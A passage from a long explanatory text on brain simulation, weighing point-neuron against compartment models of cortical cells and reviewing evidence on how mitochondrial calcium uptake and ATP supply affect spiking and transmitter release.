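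Seven layers is an upper limit on the complexity of this cell because, as Beniaguev and colleagues point out, their training may have missed a much smaller network. They released their simulated data so that others could look for one.

### Reducing the dendritic tree step by step

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found a far smaller copy using the same data. Their ELM neuron ("expressive leaky memory") stores a few slowly decaying values and updates them at each step, so it doesn't have to re-read a long window of past inputs. The most compact version, Branch-ELM, also replaces the dendritic tree with a set of simple sums. For each millisecond of simulated time it works as follows:

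1. Each of the cell's 1,278 inputs has a trace that jumps when a spike arrives and decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, as a synaptic current would.
2. The model groups neighbouring inputs into 45 virtual branches and takes a weighted sum within each. A branch covers 100 inputs, and the groups overlap.
3. A small artificial network with one hidden layer of 40 units takes the 45 branch sums and the cell's 20 stored values, called memory units, and calculates a proposed change $\Delta m$ for each memory unit.
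4. Each memory unit decays and takes in its proposed change, according to $m_t = \kappa\, m_{t-1} + \lambda(1-\kappa)\,\Delta m_t$. Here $\kappa = \exp(-\Delta t/\tau)$ is the same kind of decay factor as in an LIF neuron, with a time constant $\tau$ that training can adjust, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly new input enters.
5. Weighted sums of the memory units give the voltage at the cell body and the probability of a spike.

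Most of the reduction in size comes from the branches. If the 1,278 inputs went straight into the hidden layer along with the 20 memory units, that layer would need 1,298 × 40, or about 52,000 weights. With 45 branches, the layer needs 65 × 40, or 2,600 weights, and the branch sums need another 4,500. The complete model has 8,104 parameters, compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network, and passes the same accuracy threshold, an AUC of 0.991.

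Spieler and colleagues also fitted very small models to the same cell, including an LIF neuron and an adaptive LIF neuron, which becomes harder to excite after it fires. The last row of the table gives the result from Beniaguev and colleagues for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Spike AUC | Voltage error (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIF | 1,280 | 0.9117 | 2.29 |
| Adaptive LIF | 1,281 | 0.9115 | 2.29 |
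| ELM, one memory unit, linear sum | 1,286 | 0.9255 | 1.60 |
| Branch-ELM, 15 memory units | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 0.66 |
| Convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.9911 | 0.71 |

LIF neurons may be able to do somewhat better than this result suggests. Spieler and colleagues suspect that the fitted versions never reached their spiking threshold, which would explain why adaptation made no difference. But the one-unit ELM, which has no threshold or reset, did only slightly better. The large improvement came with more memory units and a nonlinear way of combining branches. The full ELM needed 10 to 20 memory units for accurate predictions, many more state variables than a typical point neuron has. Its accuracy also fell when the researchers removed the hidden layer.

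Branch-ELM relies on information about which inputs are neighbours. Its accuracy dropped when Spieler and colleagues ignored the real arrangement of synapses, which is direct evidence that position matters in this model cell. A plain sum was adequate within each branch, provided the model could then treat the branch totals nonlinearly. This fits the behaviour of NMDA receptors, since a large branch total means that many neighbouring inputs are active together.

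However, the data contained only random inputs, and orderly sequences along a branch rarely occur by chance, so a copy could lose most of the cell's sensitivity to order and still score above 0.99. If such sequences are common in a living brain, the copy would be less accurate there than its score suggests.

A learned copy also can't represent particular biological parts. Spieler and colleagues did not design the parameters of an ELM neuron to have biophysical meanings, and no memory unit corresponds to calcium or ATP. To see what happens when one branch gets less energy, a modeller would have to change the detailed model, generate new data and train the copy again. Learned copies are more useful for running a large network once the modeller has settled on its cells. Davison and Appukuttan (2022) discuss this use in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, a commentary on work by Oláh,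 Pedersen and Rowan.

### Does the detailed model match a living cell?

All the scores so far measure how well one model copies another. If the compartment model is wrong about the cell, an accurate copy has the same faults, and the number of layers it needs describes the model rather than the neuron. In *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both how far the copy is from the compartment model and how far the compartment model is from the neuron. They used compartment models of 37 human inhibitory neurons from three classes, and trained one artificial network per class to predict the voltage at the cell body when a steady current is injected.

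| Comparison | Voltage error | Error in number of spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned copy against compartment model | 1.7–2.7% | 12–19% |
| Compartment model against recordings | 13–24% | 35–50% |

The ranges cover the three classes. The compartment models were much further from the living cells than the copies were from the compartment models, so making the copies more accurate would do little to bring them closer to the cells. Ghafourpour and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because they had only one or two recordings per cell, and a real neuron's response varies between trials. That variation accounts for some of the gap between the compartment models and the cells. The copies ran up to 3,640 times faster than the numerical solver, but the main test used only new current strengths on model versions that were already in the training data.

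Each of those neurons had up to 60 model versions with different densities of ion channels, because many combinations reproduce a cell's recorded features about equally well. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types* (Gouwens, Berg and colleagues, 2018) reports the same ambiguity in compartment models of 170 neurons from mouse visual cortex. A classifier identified which of four broad classes a cell belonged to 81% of the time from its model's behaviour, but only 64% of the time from the model's channel densities.

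Some of the fitted values were also biologically wrong. Gouwens and colleagues had no reconstruction of the axon for most cells, and the fitting compensated by giving the remaining membrane too much capacitance. The models still responded correctly to small pulses of current. Many early versions matched the real cells' responses to the current used in fitting but stopped firing at higher currents, where the real cells continued, so the researchers had to add a penalty to exclude them. In the final set, models of fast-spiking inhibitory cells often increased their firing rate too slowly as the current rose.

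Randomness also causes a mismatch between models and neurons. When a current is close to the firing threshold, the same stimulus sometimes produces a spike and sometimes does not. A deterministic model gives the same response every time, however many compartments it has. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) presents a model that generates a range of possible responses and reproduces both outcomes. A point neuron with a suitable source of noise could also produce both, so this variability is not a reason to add branches.

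### Point neurons against recordings

Teeter, Iyer and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*, tested point-neuron models against recordings from living cells. They injected a fluctuating current, designed to resemble natural input, into 645 neurons in slices of mouse visual cortex, recorded the responses, and fitted up to five models to each cell. The simplest model was an ordinary LIF neuron with a short dead time after each spike. The others added mechanisms that the researchers measured from the cell's voltage.

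They tested each model on a fluctuating current that they had not used for fitting. The score is the share of the variation in spike timing that the model explained at a resolution of 10 milliseconds, divided by the share that the cell's own repeated responses explained. A model that explained as much of the variation as those repeated responses did would score 100%.

| Model | State variables | All cells | Inhibitory | Excitatory |
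|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIF | 1 | 70.2% | 74.7% | 68.0% |
| LIF with measured reset and a threshold that rises after a spike | 2 | 67.7% | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| LIF with after-spike currents | 3 | 72.4% | 80.7% | 67.5% |
| Both additions | 4 | 75.9% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| Both, and a threshold that follows the voltage | 5 | 77.6% | 84.1% | 74.8% |

The figures are medians. The models with reset rules needed an extra stimulus that the researchers applied to only about 250 of the cells.

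An ordinary LIF neuron did surprisingly well, and adding four more variables raised its median score by only about seven percentage points. The type of cell made a bigger difference. The LIF neuron alone scored 93.1% for one class of mostly fast-spiking inhibitory cells, while even the best model stayed below 66% for some groups of excitatory cells. After-spike currents, which stand in for channels that stay open or closed for a while after a spike, were enough on their own to improve models of inhibitory cells, but they improved models of excitatory cells only when combined with the reset rules.

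The two-variable model followed the voltage between spikes better than the ordinary LIF neuron did but predicted the spikes less well, so a model shouldn't be judged by its voltage alone. Making some parts of a model more realistic can make the target output less accurate if other parts are missing.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the poor score of the LIF neuron that Spieler and colleagues fitted, because the inputs were different. Teeter and colleagues injected current at the cell bodies of living neurons, which bypasses the dendrites. Beniaguev and colleagues distributed more than a thousand inputs across the dendrites of a model neuron. So for many cortical cells, a point neuron describes well how current at the cell body becomes spikes, but Teeter and colleagues' experiment can't show how well it describes the current that reaches the cell body from the dendrites. Gouwens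 and colleagues also injected current at the cell body, so their experiment didn't test this for their branched models either.

### Single-cell errors in a network

In a network, each cell sums input from many others, so some errors average out while others spread. The best way to learn which errors spread is to build the same network twice. The Allen Institute's *About the model* describes such a pair, which Billeh and colleagues published in 2020. Both models represent part of the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. One uses point neurons, and the other has compartment models in its central region. Every neuron has a counterpart in the other version with the same position, inputs and targets.

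Billeh and colleagues found that the two versions gave similar distributions of firing rates for the questions they investigated. That is good evidence for using point neurons in the kind of simulation described earlier, which covers one second of activity and is judged mainly on firing rates. But they had tuned both networks to reproduce recordings. Adjusting connection strengths can compensate for missing dendrites, so similar rates don't show that dendrites have no effect.

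The detailed version also had limited dendritic detail. A later study with this model, *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations*, lists 51,978 compartment models among its 230,924 neurons. The rest are LIF neurons in a ring around the core, which prevents artificial effects at the edge. The compartment models have Hodgkin–Huxley channels at the cell body, but their dendrites are passive. The comparison therefore tests whether the length and shape of the branches affect firing rates, but it hardly tests the effect of the calcium spikes that active dendritic channels produce.

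That later study also shows that branches are useful for simulating the local field potential, the slowly varying voltage outside the cells, and not just spikes. It compared the model with recordings from 58 mice that included this signal. The signal arises because current enters a neuron at one place, such as a synapse on an upper branch, and leaves at another. In a point neuron, current enters and leaves at the same place, so it produces no such signal. A point-neuron simulation meant to reproduce these recordings needs at least a separate method for estimating the signal.

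An earlier model of layer 4 in the same area lost accuracy gradually as it was simplified. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* describes a detailed network of 45,000 neurons and compares it with experiments on a range of visual stimuli. After "extreme simplification", the network still performed satisfactorily on many measurements, but its numerical agreement with experiments suffered, so whether the simpler version is good enough depends on how much error is acceptable. The rules for which neurons connect to which were critical to the original agreement, and adding detail inside cells cannot supply those rules.

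The most striking evidence for point neurons comes from the fruit fly, for which researchers have a nearly complete wiring diagram. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes an LIF model of the whole fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. The model is based mainly on the wiring and the neurotransmitter each neuron uses.

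The researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons to predict which other neurons respond to those tastes and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. They also activated each type of neuron in the brain's feeding region in turn to see which would make the motor neurons fire. They tested these predictions in living flies with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. The model correctly predicted how several tastes interact, including appealing and unpleasant ones. In the model, activating touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae excited a small group of cells in the circuit for antennal grooming.

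The model made these predictions about behaviour without dendrites or organelles. However, most of them concern which neurons become active, and such predictions can be right even when the timing is far off. They also involve immediate responses to taste and touch rather than learning, and circuits in which the wiring may determine most of the outcome. The fly results show that point neurons can be enough for some whole-brain questions, but they provide little evidence on whether a pyramidal cell with 25 possible NMDA spikes can also be reduced to a point neuron.

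Dendritic complexity may also help a network perform tasks, even if it isn't needed to reproduce average firing. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, joined ELM neurons into networks and trained them to add pairs of spoken digits and to predict text. With a fixed total number of parameters, networks with a moderate number of moderately complex neurons did better than those with many simple neurons or a few very complex ones. On the text task, quadrupling the parameters changed the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each.

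This result gives designers of artificial networks a reason to consider more complex units. In a brain simulation, however, the brain being copied fixes the number of neurons. The result suggests that replacing complex cells with the same number of simple ones could make the network less capable. That loss would be easier to see in a test of behaviour than in a comparison of firing rates.

### Making the choice, and noticing a wrong one

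In *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) consider detailed models indispensable for questions about dendritic integration, the fine arrangement of synapses, spike timing and simulated electrical recordings. Point neurons are easiest to justify when the wiring is well known and the goal is to predict firing rates or which cells respond to a stimulus. In those cases, adding several state variables to each cell is usually a better use of compute than adding branches, because the variables capture adaptation with little extra computation.

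Compartment models are justified when the simulation's target depends on something that happens in part of a cell. Long-term learning may be such a target, since calcium near a synapse helps determine whether that synapse changes. A learned reduction such as Branch-ELM falls between point neurons and compartment models, and is suitable when only the output spikes matter and the inputs resemble those it was trained on.

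A modeller can test whether a particular cell needs a compartment model by running one twice with realistic inputs. In the second run, they move each input to a random branch, keep its timing, and adjust its strength so that the synapse, acting alone, still has the same effect at the cell body. If the target output stays within the tolerance, input position doesn't matter and a point neuron should be enough. The inputs need to include any clusters and sequences that occur in the living brain, because purely random inputs have few of either and would make the branches look less important than they are. Few experiments can currently supply such inputs for a whole cell, so the answer will often be provisional.

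The clearest sign that a model is too simple is that it needs new parameters for each new situation. In the recordings by Teeter and colleagues, models without adaptation had trouble reproducing a cell's firing at several input strengths with one set of parameters. Fitting each strength separately could have hidden this problem. Errors that appear mainly when many inputs arrive together are another sign, and point more specifically to missing NMDA spikes. If the real circuit's response to blocking NMDA receptors is known, a network that matches ordinary activity but not that response also points to missing NMDA spikes.

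Too much detail is harder to notice, because the model usually still fits. One sign is that several sets of parameters match the recordings equally well but give different predictions for a condition nobody has measured. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings are often insufficient to determine a model's parameters uniquely, and recommend perturbing cells to get better data. Another sign is that the model differs from the living cell much more than the detailed and simple versions differ from each other. In that case, better measurements would improve the simulation more than extra compartments would.

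A modeller who uses point neurons for the full simulation may still need a compartment model to test the effects of mitochondria. By absorbing calcium and supplying ATP, a mitochondrion first affects the nearby membrane and synapses. A point neuron would spread that effect over the whole cell, so the modeller could not measure it locally. A compartment model can show whether a local change reaches the cell body and alters the spikes, or fades within the branch where it began.

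## Testing whether mitochondria change spiking and transmitter release

Mitochondria could change a neuron's signals within seconds, by absorbing calcium or failing to make enough ATP, and over hours or days, by adjusting how strongly the cell responds to its inputs. Researchers have tested these possibilities in living neurons, usually by blocking, removing or relocating mitochondria. These experiments show whether mitochondria affect the cell, but not whether a simulation has to track them, because the model's existing parameters can include a steady influence. For example, a release probability measured in a healthy synapse already includes the effect of that synapse's mitochondria. A modeller might need to add mitochondria only if they change during the simulation.

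### How calcium moves through a nerve terminal

When a spike lets calcium into a nerve terminal, some of it enters the mitochondria through the mitochondrial calcium uniporter, a channel in their inner membrane. A voltage of about −150 millivolts across that membrane pulls the positively charged calcium in. Walters and Usachev (2023), in *Mitochondrial calcium cycling in neuronal function and neurodegeneration*, give the rate of uptake as proportional to the calcium concentration outside the mitochondria raised to a power of about 2 to 2.5, so doubling the concentration makes uptake four to six times as fast. Mitochondria should therefore take up little calcium after a single spike and much more once calcium has built up.

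Mitochondria in intact neurons can begin taking up calcium at 0.2 to 0.3 micromolar, only two or three times the resting level. One reason is MICU3, a regulatory protein found mainly in the nervous system, which lets the uniporter open at lower calcium concentrations. Experiments on isolated mitochondria once suggested that uptake needed 10 to 20 micromolar, which would have limited it to intense activity or disease.

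Most of the calcium inside a mitochondrion binds to phosphate. At low loads, about 4,000 calcium ions are bound for every free one, so the mitochondrion can absorb a lot of calcium before its free calcium rises much. An exchanger then slowly returns calcium to the surrounding fluid and takes in sodium. Walters and Usachev cite estimates of this return rate that differ by a factor of 300 or more. Even the highest, about 23 micromolar per second, is far below the fastest uptake rate of about 200 micromolar per second. Mitochondria therefore lower the peak of a calcium signal and prolong its tail.

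### Blocking uptake at a giant synapse

The calyx of Held, in the part of the brainstem that processes sound, is a nerve terminal large enough to attach an electrode to. In *Presynaptic Mitochondrial Calcium Sequestration Influences Transmission at Mammalian Central Synapses*, Billups and Forsythe (2002) recorded from this terminal and the neuron it contacts in brain slices from young rats. Four brief pulses raised calcium in the terminal to 8.5 micromolar. Calcium inside the mitochondria took 47 milliseconds to reach half its peak and about 1.5 seconds to fall by half.

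Billups and Forsythe stopped mitochondrial calcium uptake with drugs that collapse the voltage across the mitochondrial membrane. This also stops mitochondria from making ATP, so they supplied ATP through the electrode. They then gave a burst of 20 pulses in 100 milliseconds, waited half a second, and gave one test pulse to see how far the synapse had recovered. The responses during the burst did not change, but the response to the test pulse fell by about half. Ru360, a drug that blocks the uniporter directly, had a similar effect.

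The change in calcium removal fits this result. After the burst, most of the calcium normally disappears with a time constant $\tau$ of 45 milliseconds. The fraction of this fast component left after half a second is $e^{-500/\tau}$, which is almost zero. Blocking uptake raised $\tau$ to 239 milliseconds, which would leave about 12%.

| Condition | Time constant (ms) | Fast component left after 500 ms | Response to test pulse |
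|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45 | 0.002% | 81% of first response |
| Uptake blocked | 239 | 12% | 40% of first response |
| Uptake blocked, extra calcium buffer | 73 | 0.1% | No significant effect of the block |

The last row is the most useful for a modeller. When Billups and Forsythe added more EGTA, a chemical that binds calcium, blocking the mitochondria no longer affected recovery. EGTA could therefore substitute for the mitochondria in this test, and a simulation could presumably replace them with a faster rate of calcium removal. The evidence is thin, since each recovery figure comes from three recordings.

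Billups and Forsythe suggest that leftover calcium may weaken the next response by interfering with the recycling of vesicles, even though calcium triggers release. Medler and Gleason (2002), in *Mitochondrial Ca(2+) buffering regulates synaptic transmission between retinal amacrine cells*, found a different cause at synapses in the retina. Blocking mitochondrial uptake there raised calcium enough to trigger release at rest but weakened transmission during activity, probably because the extra calcium made the calcium channels shut down. A modeller therefore can't assume that removing mitochondria has the same effect on every synapse.

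### Terminals with and without a mitochondrion

Many terminals have no mitochondrion, so researchers can compare terminals with and without one, without using drugs. In *LKB1 Regulates Mitochondria-Dependent Presynaptic Calcium Clearance and Neurotransmitter Release Properties*, Kwon, Sando and colleagues (2016) found mitochondria at about half of the terminals of cultured mouse cortical neurons. In *Miro1‐dependent mitochondrial positioning drives the rescaling of presynaptic Ca2+ signals*, Vaccaro, Devine and colleagues (2016) found them at about 34% of terminals in cultures from the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

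Vaccaro and colleagues used a fluorescent sensor to compare calcium in the two kinds of terminal along the same axon. The table shows the rise in the sensor's brightness as a multiple of its resting brightness.

| Stimulus | With mitochondrion | Without mitochondrion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 spikes at 10 per second | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 spikes at 100 per second | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 20 spikes at 5 per second | 0.9 | 1.3 |
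| 20 spikes at 10 per second | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 20 spikes at 100 per second | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 spikes at 10 per second | 1.9 | 3.5 |

A single spike also produced no significant difference. The number of spikes seems to matter more than their rate, since 20 spikes had an effect whether they took four seconds or a fifth of a second. *Presynaptic Mitochondria Communicate With Release Sites for Spatio-Temporal Regulation of Exocytosis* reports something similar at the nerve terminals that control mouse muscles, where calcium in the mitochondria reached half its maximum after 13 to 19 spikes, at rates from 20 to 100 per second.

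The threshold of 10 to 20 spikes is uncertain. Kwon and colleagues saw higher calcium in terminals without mitochondria after only 10 spikes. But Chouhan, Zhang and colleagues concluded that mitochondria in motor nerve terminals have little influence on calcium at the nerves' natural firing rates (*Presynaptic mitochondria in functionally different motor neurons exhibit similar affinities for Ca2+*).

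When Vaccaro and colleagues blocked the uniporter with Ru360, the difference between terminals with and without mitochondria disappeared. This supports calcium uptake as the cause, but the reading for terminals without mitochondria was lower in the treated cultures (3.8) than in the untreated ones (4.9). A drug that acts only on mitochondria should not have lowered it. The readings came from different neurons, so ordinary variation may explain this difference.

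The effect on transmitter release is harder to interpret. Kwon and colleagues labelled vesicles with a protein that lights up when a vesicle opens. During trains of 20 or 100 spikes, terminals without a mitochondrion released a 50–80% larger share of their vesicles than terminals with one. But terminals without a mitochondrion also had fewer vesicles, and the two kinds gave the same signal before the researchers adjusted for this.

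Suppose a terminal with a mitochondrion has 100 vesicles and releases 10% of them in a burst, while a terminal without one has 60 and releases 16.7%. Each releases 10 vesicles. A model that included the difference in percentage released but gave both terminals 100 vesicles would make the second one release 67% too many. Leaving mitochondria out of the model, so that both terminals had 100 vesicles and released 10%, would be more accurate.

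Vaccaro and colleagues did find a difference when they didn't adjust for the number of vesicles. During 200 spikes, the release signal was 3.2 in terminals without a mitochondrion and 2.3 in those with one. The two studies used different neurons and spike trains, so it remains unclear how much the total amount of transmitter usually differs. Both studies measured release over a whole train, not the release probability for a single spike. Since a single spike produced similar calcium in both kinds of terminal, mitochondria probably affect how release changes during a train more than how it starts.

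Kwon and colleagues found further evidence that mitochondria affect transmitter release in neurons without LKB1, an enzyme that helps maintain the supply of uniporters. Normal cortical synapses weaken over a train of 10 spikes at 10 per second, but the synapses of these neurons did not. They also released more transmitter late, after the spike had passed. Adding either extra uniporters or a chemical that binds calcium restored the normal weakening and reduced the late release. The first response in each train was also abnormally small, but extra uniporters did not correct that, so LKB1 must affect the synapse in other ways too.

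The amount of calcium that mitochondria take up also matters. *Mitochondrial Ca2+ Signaling at the Tripartite Synapse*, a 2026 review, associates impaired uptake with larger calcium signals and unstable transmission at high firing rates, but adds that a moderate reduction can increase release. Changing the shape of mitochondria has less predictable effects. In *Mitofusin 2 sustains the axonal mitochondrial network to support presynaptic Ca2+ homeostasis*, reducing mitofusin 2, a protein that helps mitochondria join together, lowered calcium in the terminal, even after one spike, and the calcium cleared sooner. The opposite might be expected, because Seager and colleagues describe evidence that joined mitochondria absorb calcium faster. Cells have days to adjust to a genetic change like this, so its effects may not come directly from the mitochondria.

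A simulation of a few seconds doesn't need a separate model of each mitochondrion to capture these effects. Whether a terminal has a mitochondrion hardly changes in that time, and the effect depends on recent spikes, which equations for short-term plasticity already include. The modeller could give different plasticity parameters to terminals with and without mitochondria, but this is unnecessary if the parameters come from recordings of each synapse.

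### Effects on the spike itself

A change in calcium at an axon terminal affects the next cell. To change the neuron's own spikes, mitochondria would have to act nearer to where those spikes begin, in the first stretch of the axon. *Robust activity-dependent mitochondrial calcium dynamics at the AIS is dispensable* directly tests this in layer 5 pyramidal neurons, the cell type that Beniaguev and colleagues copied with an artificial network. Mitochondria cluster in this part of the axon and absorb calcium strongly when the cell fires. When Ru360 was used to block this uptake completely, the neurons still generated spikes normally.

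The slow afterhyperpolarisation, a dip in voltage that follows firing and makes another spike less likely, did last longer without uptake. Mitochondria could therefore affect the spacing of later spikes even though each spike forms normally. A point neuron with an adaptation current can represent the longer dip if that current decays more slowly, so a simulation does not need organelles or even branches to reproduce this finding.

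Walters and Usachev report that mice lacking the uniporter throughout the body showed no deficit in movement or cognitive performance. This is strong evidence that an animal can behave normally without the usual route for mitochondrial calcium uptake, but weaker evidence that a simulation can omit it. The mice could have compensated during development, and some of their mitochondria still absorbed calcium by another route. The survivors may also be unrepresentative, because in one common strain all the embryos without the uniporter died. A simulation that copies an ordinary brain and then removes uptake would not have compensated for the loss, so it might behave less normally than the mice.

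### Whether ATP runs short

Most neuron models assume that ATP never runs short. Rangaraju, Calloway and Ryan (2014), in *Activity-driven local ATP synthesis is required for synaptic function*, tested this assumption with a sensor based on the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. Resting terminals from rat hippocampus contained about 1.4 millimolar of ATP, or roughly a million molecules each. The researchers then made the neurons fire 600 spikes in a minute. The average ATP level fell by 0.012 millimolar during that minute, which is less than 1% and well within the measurement uncertainty. Over the next six minutes, it was about 0.15 millimolar below its starting level.

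The ATP level stayed steady because the terminals sped up ATP production as they used it. When Rangaraju and colleagues blocked production in the mitochondria, the same firing lowered ATP by 0.35 millimolar. Blocking glycolysis, the pathway outside the mitochondria, lowered it by 0.44 millimolar. With both blocked, a terminal in an active network lost half its ATP in about two minutes.

Calcium is part of the signal to make more ATP. In *The distinct roles of calcium in rapid control of neuronal glycolysis*, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues used brain slices from mice without the uniporter to show that calcium inside mitochondria directly speeds up their energy metabolism. Without MICU3, mitochondria in axons fail to speed up ATP production during firing, and terminals that depend on mitochondrial fuels work poorly. A modeller who leaves out calcium uptake but holds ATP constant is therefore still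 assuming that uptake helps maintain the ATP supply.

Losing ATP production impairs vesicle retrieval sooner than transmitter release. After five minutes without glycolysis, ATP had fallen by only 18% and terminals still released transmitter, but they could no longer properly retrieve the vesicles they had used in a train of 100 spikes. Blocking mitochondrial ATP production slowed retrieval after 100 spikes and stopped it after 600. *GLUT4 mobilization supports energetic demands of active synapses* reports a similar failure during sustained firing in neurons without GLUT4, a protein that brings glucose into the terminal.

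Light activity is much less vulnerable to the loss of mitochondrial ATP. In *Differential presynaptic ATP supply for basal and high demand*, either glycolysis or mitochondria alone could sustain basic transmission between hippocampal neurons for up to 20 minutes. Blocking both stopped transmission, and blocking only the mitochondria slowed recovery after the synapse had used up its vesicles. *Developmental shift to mitochondrial respiration for energetic support of sustained transmission* reports a similar result at the calyx of Held, where losing either source had almost no effect on short bursts over 20 minutes.

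Neuroscience News' *Depleted ATP Levels Causes Neural Dysfunction in Model of Neurodegenerative Disease* reports that measured energy levels were the same in terminals with and without mitochondria, apparently because ATP diffuses quickly between them. Under normal conditions, then, a mitochondrion's position matters for calcium but hardly for energy, which is a good reason not to give every synapse its own ATP variable.

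Newer measurements suggest that ATP falls slightly when neurons fire. Straub, Kunstmann and colleagues (2025), in *Presynaptic ATP Decreases During Physiological‐Like Activity in Neurons Tuned for High‐Frequency Transmission*, studied large terminals that normally carry spikes at high rates, in slices of mouse cerebellum. Firing that resembled natural activity lowered ATP by about 0.15 millimolar, or 6%, from a resting level of about 2.6 millimolar. ATP also fell at the calyx of Held when they replayed a spike sequence they had recorded from an anaesthetised mouse while it heard a tone. Weak stimulation lowered ATP at ordinary small synapses in hippocampal cultures as well.

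That last result conflicts with the steady level that Rangaraju and colleagues found in the same kind of neuron. The cells' fuel may explain the difference. Rangaraju and colleagues kept their cells in 30 millimolar glucose, while Straub and colleagues used 2 millimolar glucose with some lactate and pyruvate, which is closer to conditions in the brain. However, Straub and colleagues also cite experiments in living mice in which ATP in the cortex held steady while researchers stimulated the whiskers.

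A fall of 6% may have little effect on many of the cell's processes. For a pump whose speed follows the standard enzyme equation,

$$v = v_{max}\,\frac{[\mathrm{ATP}]}{K_m + [\mathrm{ATP}]},$$

ATP acts at two sites on the pump that acidifies vesicles so that they can refill. For one of these sites, Rangaraju and colleagues cite a $K_m$, the ATP concentration at which the pump runs at half its maximum speed, of about 2 millimolar. If that site alone set the speed, a fall in ATP from 2.6 to 2.45 millimolar would slow the pump by less than 3%. This estimate may be too low, because using ATP also produces ADP, which is normally much scarcer, so its level rises by a larger proportion. Straub and colleagues note that even a 5% fall in ATP can significantly reduce the energy available from each molecule.

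In their own model, a rise in ADP could by itself explain the faster production of ATP during firing, if the terminals' maximum rate of production was three times the rate they had measured. If that is right, a simulation could estimate ATP from a terminal's recent activity, without following the reactions inside its mitochondria. It would still need this estimate only where firing is heavy enough for the change to matter.

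### Changes over hours and days

Mitochondria also move, and activity influences where they stop. The protein Miro1 links mitochondria to the motors that carry them and halts them where calcium is high. Vaccaro and colleagues silenced cultured neurons for 48 hours and found that the share of terminals with a mitochondrion fell to 17%. Removing inhibition for the same period, which makes the network more active, raised the share to 50%, compared with 29% in the control cultures for that experiment. The total number of mitochondria in the axons did not change.

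This could act as slow negative feedback, because mitochondria that gather at busy terminals reduce calcium signals there. Silencing the neurons had the opposite effect, raising the average calcium response from 1.3 to 2.5. In neurons with a version of Miro1 that could not sense calcium, neither the mitochondria nor the calcium response changed in this way.

But relocation alone seems too weak to explain the increase. Based on the readings of 1.9 and 3.5 that Vaccaro and colleagues obtained for 100 spikes, lowering the share of occupied terminals from 34% to 17% would raise the average response by about 10%, whereas the observed response almost doubled. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different cultures. Neurons with the altered Miro1 also had a high response before silencing, which left less room for an increase. Relocation may contribute to the adjustment, but other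 changes probably contribute more.

Networks of neurons also tend to return to a particular average firing rate, called the set point, after a disturbance. *Mitochondrial Regulation of the Hippocampal Firing Rate Set Point and Seizure Susceptibility* (Styr et al., 2019) found that mitochondria help determine this rate. Blocking the mitochondrial enzyme DHODH with the drug teriflunomide lowered average firing in hippocampal networks, and it stayed low. When the researchers then pushed activity up or down, the networks still compensated but returned to the new, lower rate. The drug also lowered firing rates in living mice and made seizures less likely.

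This is the clearest case of mitochondria controlling an output that almost every simulation would have to reproduce. But the researchers moved the set point with a drug, so the result does not show that it moves much in a healthy animal. A simulation that includes this kind of compensation needs a target firing rate for each cell or network, which can usually be taken from recordings. It would need to calculate the target from the state of the mitochondria only if that state changed, for example through illness, ageing or medication.

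*Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (Padamsey et al., 2022) studied a more ordinary disturbance, hunger, by recording from the visual cortex of mice on restricted food. Excitatory synapses passed less current, so those currents used 29% less ATP. The neurons still fired at about their usual rate because their resting voltage was closer to threshold and each unit of current changed the voltage more. But their responses became more variable. Neurons in this area respond best to edges at a particular angle, and the range of angles that excited them grew by 32%. The mice also became worse at telling similar patterns apart.

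A test of fine vision would reveal this loss of precision, but a check of firing rates alone would miss it. The effect doesn't show that the model needs mitochondria, because the neurons seem to have been saving energy in response to a signal from the body, not failing because their own ATP had run out. The loss accompanied low levels of leptin, a hormone that reflects the body's fat reserves, and giving the mice leptin reversed it. A simulation could represent a hungry animal by changing synaptic strength and two membrane properties. If the animal eats during the simulated period, one slowly changing value for the whole brain might be enough.

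### When the past matters

Fixed parameters fail when two terminals with the same parameters and recent spikes respond differently because of what happened to them earlier. Calcium stored in mitochondria can cause this. Billups and Forsythe describe an experiment by Tang and Zucker at a crustacean nerve-muscle junction, where calcium leaking back out of the mitochondria strengthened transmission after 7 to 10 minutes of rapid stimulation. Equations that follow only the last second of spikes could not predict that. Such equations might do much better at the calyx of Held, where mitochondria release half the calcium from a short burst within about 1.5 seconds.

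None of these findings requires a simulation of one second of resting activity to track mitochondria, as long as its parameters come from intact neurons under similar conditions. Over an hour of behaviour, a simulation that leaves them out could miss the slow return of calcium after long firing and the fall in ATP in the busiest terminals. Over a month, the positions of mitochondria, the firing-rate set point and the animal's nutrition might change, but slowly enough for a program to update them rarely.

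Experimenters could test for the first of these effects more directly than by blocking the organelle. They could stimulate a terminal for ten minutes, gently in one run and heavily in another, and end both runs with a pause and the same one-second train of spikes. If the responses to that train differed by more than the tolerance, and the model's existing equations did not predict the difference, the model would need another state variable. Repeating the comparison with the uniporter blocked would show whether that variable should represent mitochondrial calcium.

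## Testing which sub-cellular processes learning depends on

The case for simulating organelles is stronger when the simulation has to learn. A modeller can reproduce a spike from voltages and ion channels alone. But enzymes and newly made proteins inside the cell produce the lasting changes in a synapse, so a model that learns needs either that chemistry or a rule that stands in for it.

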